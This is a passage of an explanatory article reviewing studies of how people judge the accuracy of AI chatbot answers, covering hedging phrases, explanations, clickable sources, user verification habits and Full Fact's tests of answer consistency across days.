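Readers did only slightly better than chance. They were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, often giving high estimates for answers that were much less reliable. The models' probabilities contained useful information that the text didn't convey. The researchers had chosen questions spread across low and high model confidence, which probably made the models' scores better than they would have been on an ordinary set.

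Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants weren't experts in the subjects, so doubting the model's answer didn't help them find a better one.

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

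### Style that does track errors

Other properties of an answer, such as whether it hedges, can tell a reader more about its accuracy than fluency does. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports how nine models from 2023 answered multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express their certainty or explain their reasoning. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers 32%. Part of this difference may come from combining the models' results, because two of the smaller models hedged more often than they expressed certainty.

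A hedge can be strong evidence that an answer is false, even if the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is true. Suppose half of a model's answers are true, and it hedges 5% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. A hedged answer then has a 14% chance of being true, while an unhedged one has only a 58% chance, because 70% of the false answers have no hedge.

A contradiction in an answer also shows that at least one statement is false, however well the model wrote it. But many wrong answers don't contradict themselves. In one set of 12 explanations for wrong answers, only three contained inconsistencies. Even if explanations for right answers never contained any, finding a consistent explanation would raise the chance that an answer is right only from 50% to 57%.

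Missing detail could also be a clue, as when a model gives a year but no day. It is less dependable because a model can invent the detail, as the 27% in Illingworth's summary shows.

### When there is no hedge

Readers seem to treat a plain statement as a confident one. *Relying on the Unreliable* describes a game in which 25 people saw trivia questions about obscure capital cities and the first words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after an expression of certainty, and just as often after a plain opening such as "The answer is". After a hedge, they opted to look it up about 90% of the time.

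Readers had little reason to trust the models' plain statements this much. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the models' answers expressed any certainty or doubt. If half of all answers were right, and all of that 5% were hedges on wrong answers, a plain statement would still be right only 53% of the time.

In longer versions of the game, participants answered 50 questions and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on the agent. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, the agent stated five wrong answers with certainty during the first 20 questions. Participants averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, although the agent had stopped stating wrong answers with certainty. When the agent instead hedged five right answers, participants averaged 66% at first but recovered to 98%.

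Each version had only 25 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the results suggest that readers can learn to use hedges if the hedges are reliable. They also suggest that a few confident errors can make readers worse at judging the agent's replies, even after those errors stop.

### Adding "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges with 404 people and eight yes/no medical questions. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, but the researchers presented them as the work of a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could use any other resources.

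| What participants saw | Gave the system's answer | Were right | Searched the web themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| Half the answers with "I'm not sure, but" or similar | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| Half the answers with "It's not clear, but" or similar | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No answers from the system | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

The first-person hedge raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, which was statistically significant. The impersonal hedge had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two wordings, so these results don't establish that the first person works better.

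The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The first-person hedges helped by making people more careful. When the system was right, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. When the system was wrong, it raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. Hedges that appeared more often on wrong answers should avoid some of the loss in accuracy and help more.

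People without access to the system did best, mainly because half of the system's answers were wrong. Participants with access to unhedged answers were right 88.5% of the time when the system was right and 33.0% when it was wrong. Those without access scored 77.9% and 64.7% on the same questions. If people used a better system in the same way, it would have to be right about 75% of the time before it improved their accuracy. Many current assistants are more accurate than that on everyday questions, so the finding that people did best without access may not apply to them.

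First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system: their average willingness score was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. A developer who adds useful hedges could therefore lose users to a rival whose system sounds more certain. Microsoft includes first-person hedges in its design advice, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

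### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Hedges can help a reader decide which answers to check, but the rest of the answer matters too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model named Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and with and without clickable sources.

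The first three rows of this table come from that experiment, and the others compare its results with the earlier ones:

| Cue | Effect on readers | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | More reliance on right and wrong answers | None, since it also increases errors |
| Clickable sources | More reliance on right answers, less on wrong ones | Good |
| Contradictions in an explanation | Less reliance on wrong answers | Limited, from three explanations |
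| A longer explanation | More confidence, no better judgement | None |
| "I'm not sure, but" | Less agreement, higher accuracy | Good, even with random hedges |
| "It's not clear, but" | Similar but weaker effects | Inconclusive |
| Hedges matched to token probabilities | Better judgement of which answers are right | Promising, from a simulation |

Steyvers and colleagues ran the simulation in the last row. They had tested every level of certainty on every kind of question, so they could keep only the cases in which low-confidence answers came with "I am not sure" and high-confidence ones with "I am sure". In these cases, readers' estimates came closer to the models' accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

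A model's explanation of its answer can look like evidence, but it comes from the same model and may contain the same mistake. A source is more useful because it gives the reader something outside the model to check, though it may be irrelevant or even invented.

The evidence on contradictions is mixed. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes another test with an assistant named Theta. Contradictory explanations lowered people's confidence in their own answers but had no reliable effect on their accuracy. Participants were more confident when Theta was wrong (an average rating of 5.10) than when it was right (4.82). The suggested reason is that the right answers seemed wrong to them, so a reader's intuition can also be a poor guide.

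### Whether people open the links

A link helps most if someone reads the page behind it. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Even that figure may overstate how often people click. In the medical experiment, participants clicked on a link for 31% to 35% of the answers but claimed to have used the linked sources for 64% to 72%. One participant said it was enough that a link's title agreed with the answer.

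*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on model output without checking its accuracy. The paper suggests that users often trust the output because the language sounds plausible. That may be part of the reason, but some people presumably skip the check because the task is unimportant or the tool has usually been right.

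### Answers that change between days

Asking a model the same question again can expose an error that careful reading wouldn't, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for one person. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tests whether models answer consistently. The charity's staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, then assessed repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Those questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

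The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to the whole UK. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Someone who got one of these answers and asked only once would have had no other answer to compare it with.

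In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked models about claims its reporters were checking, once just before publishing each article and again afterwards. It found 39 major errors in five months, some of which included very specific details. ChatGPT, for example, attributed a video of a fire in Glasgow to an Israeli news outlet and gave an exact date and the name of a street in Tel Aviv.

After the article appeared, all the models that had classified a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real gave corrected answers. xAI's Grok retracted a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then generated the false claim that he wasn't the mayor. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still classified an AI-generated picture of Earth as genuine.

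Several corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, so the models had found new information between the two attempts. In repeated sampling, the birthday answers changed although no new information was available. A user who gets different answers on two days usually can't tell whether the model found new information, and the later answer isn't always better.

The trial doesn't give an error rate, because Full Fact reported the number of errors without the total number of answers. OpenAI and Google objected that the researchers had used developer interfaces instead of the ordinary apps. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. If a model couldn't open a link, its answer could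 only have been a guess about what the picture showed or a statement that it couldn't see the picture.
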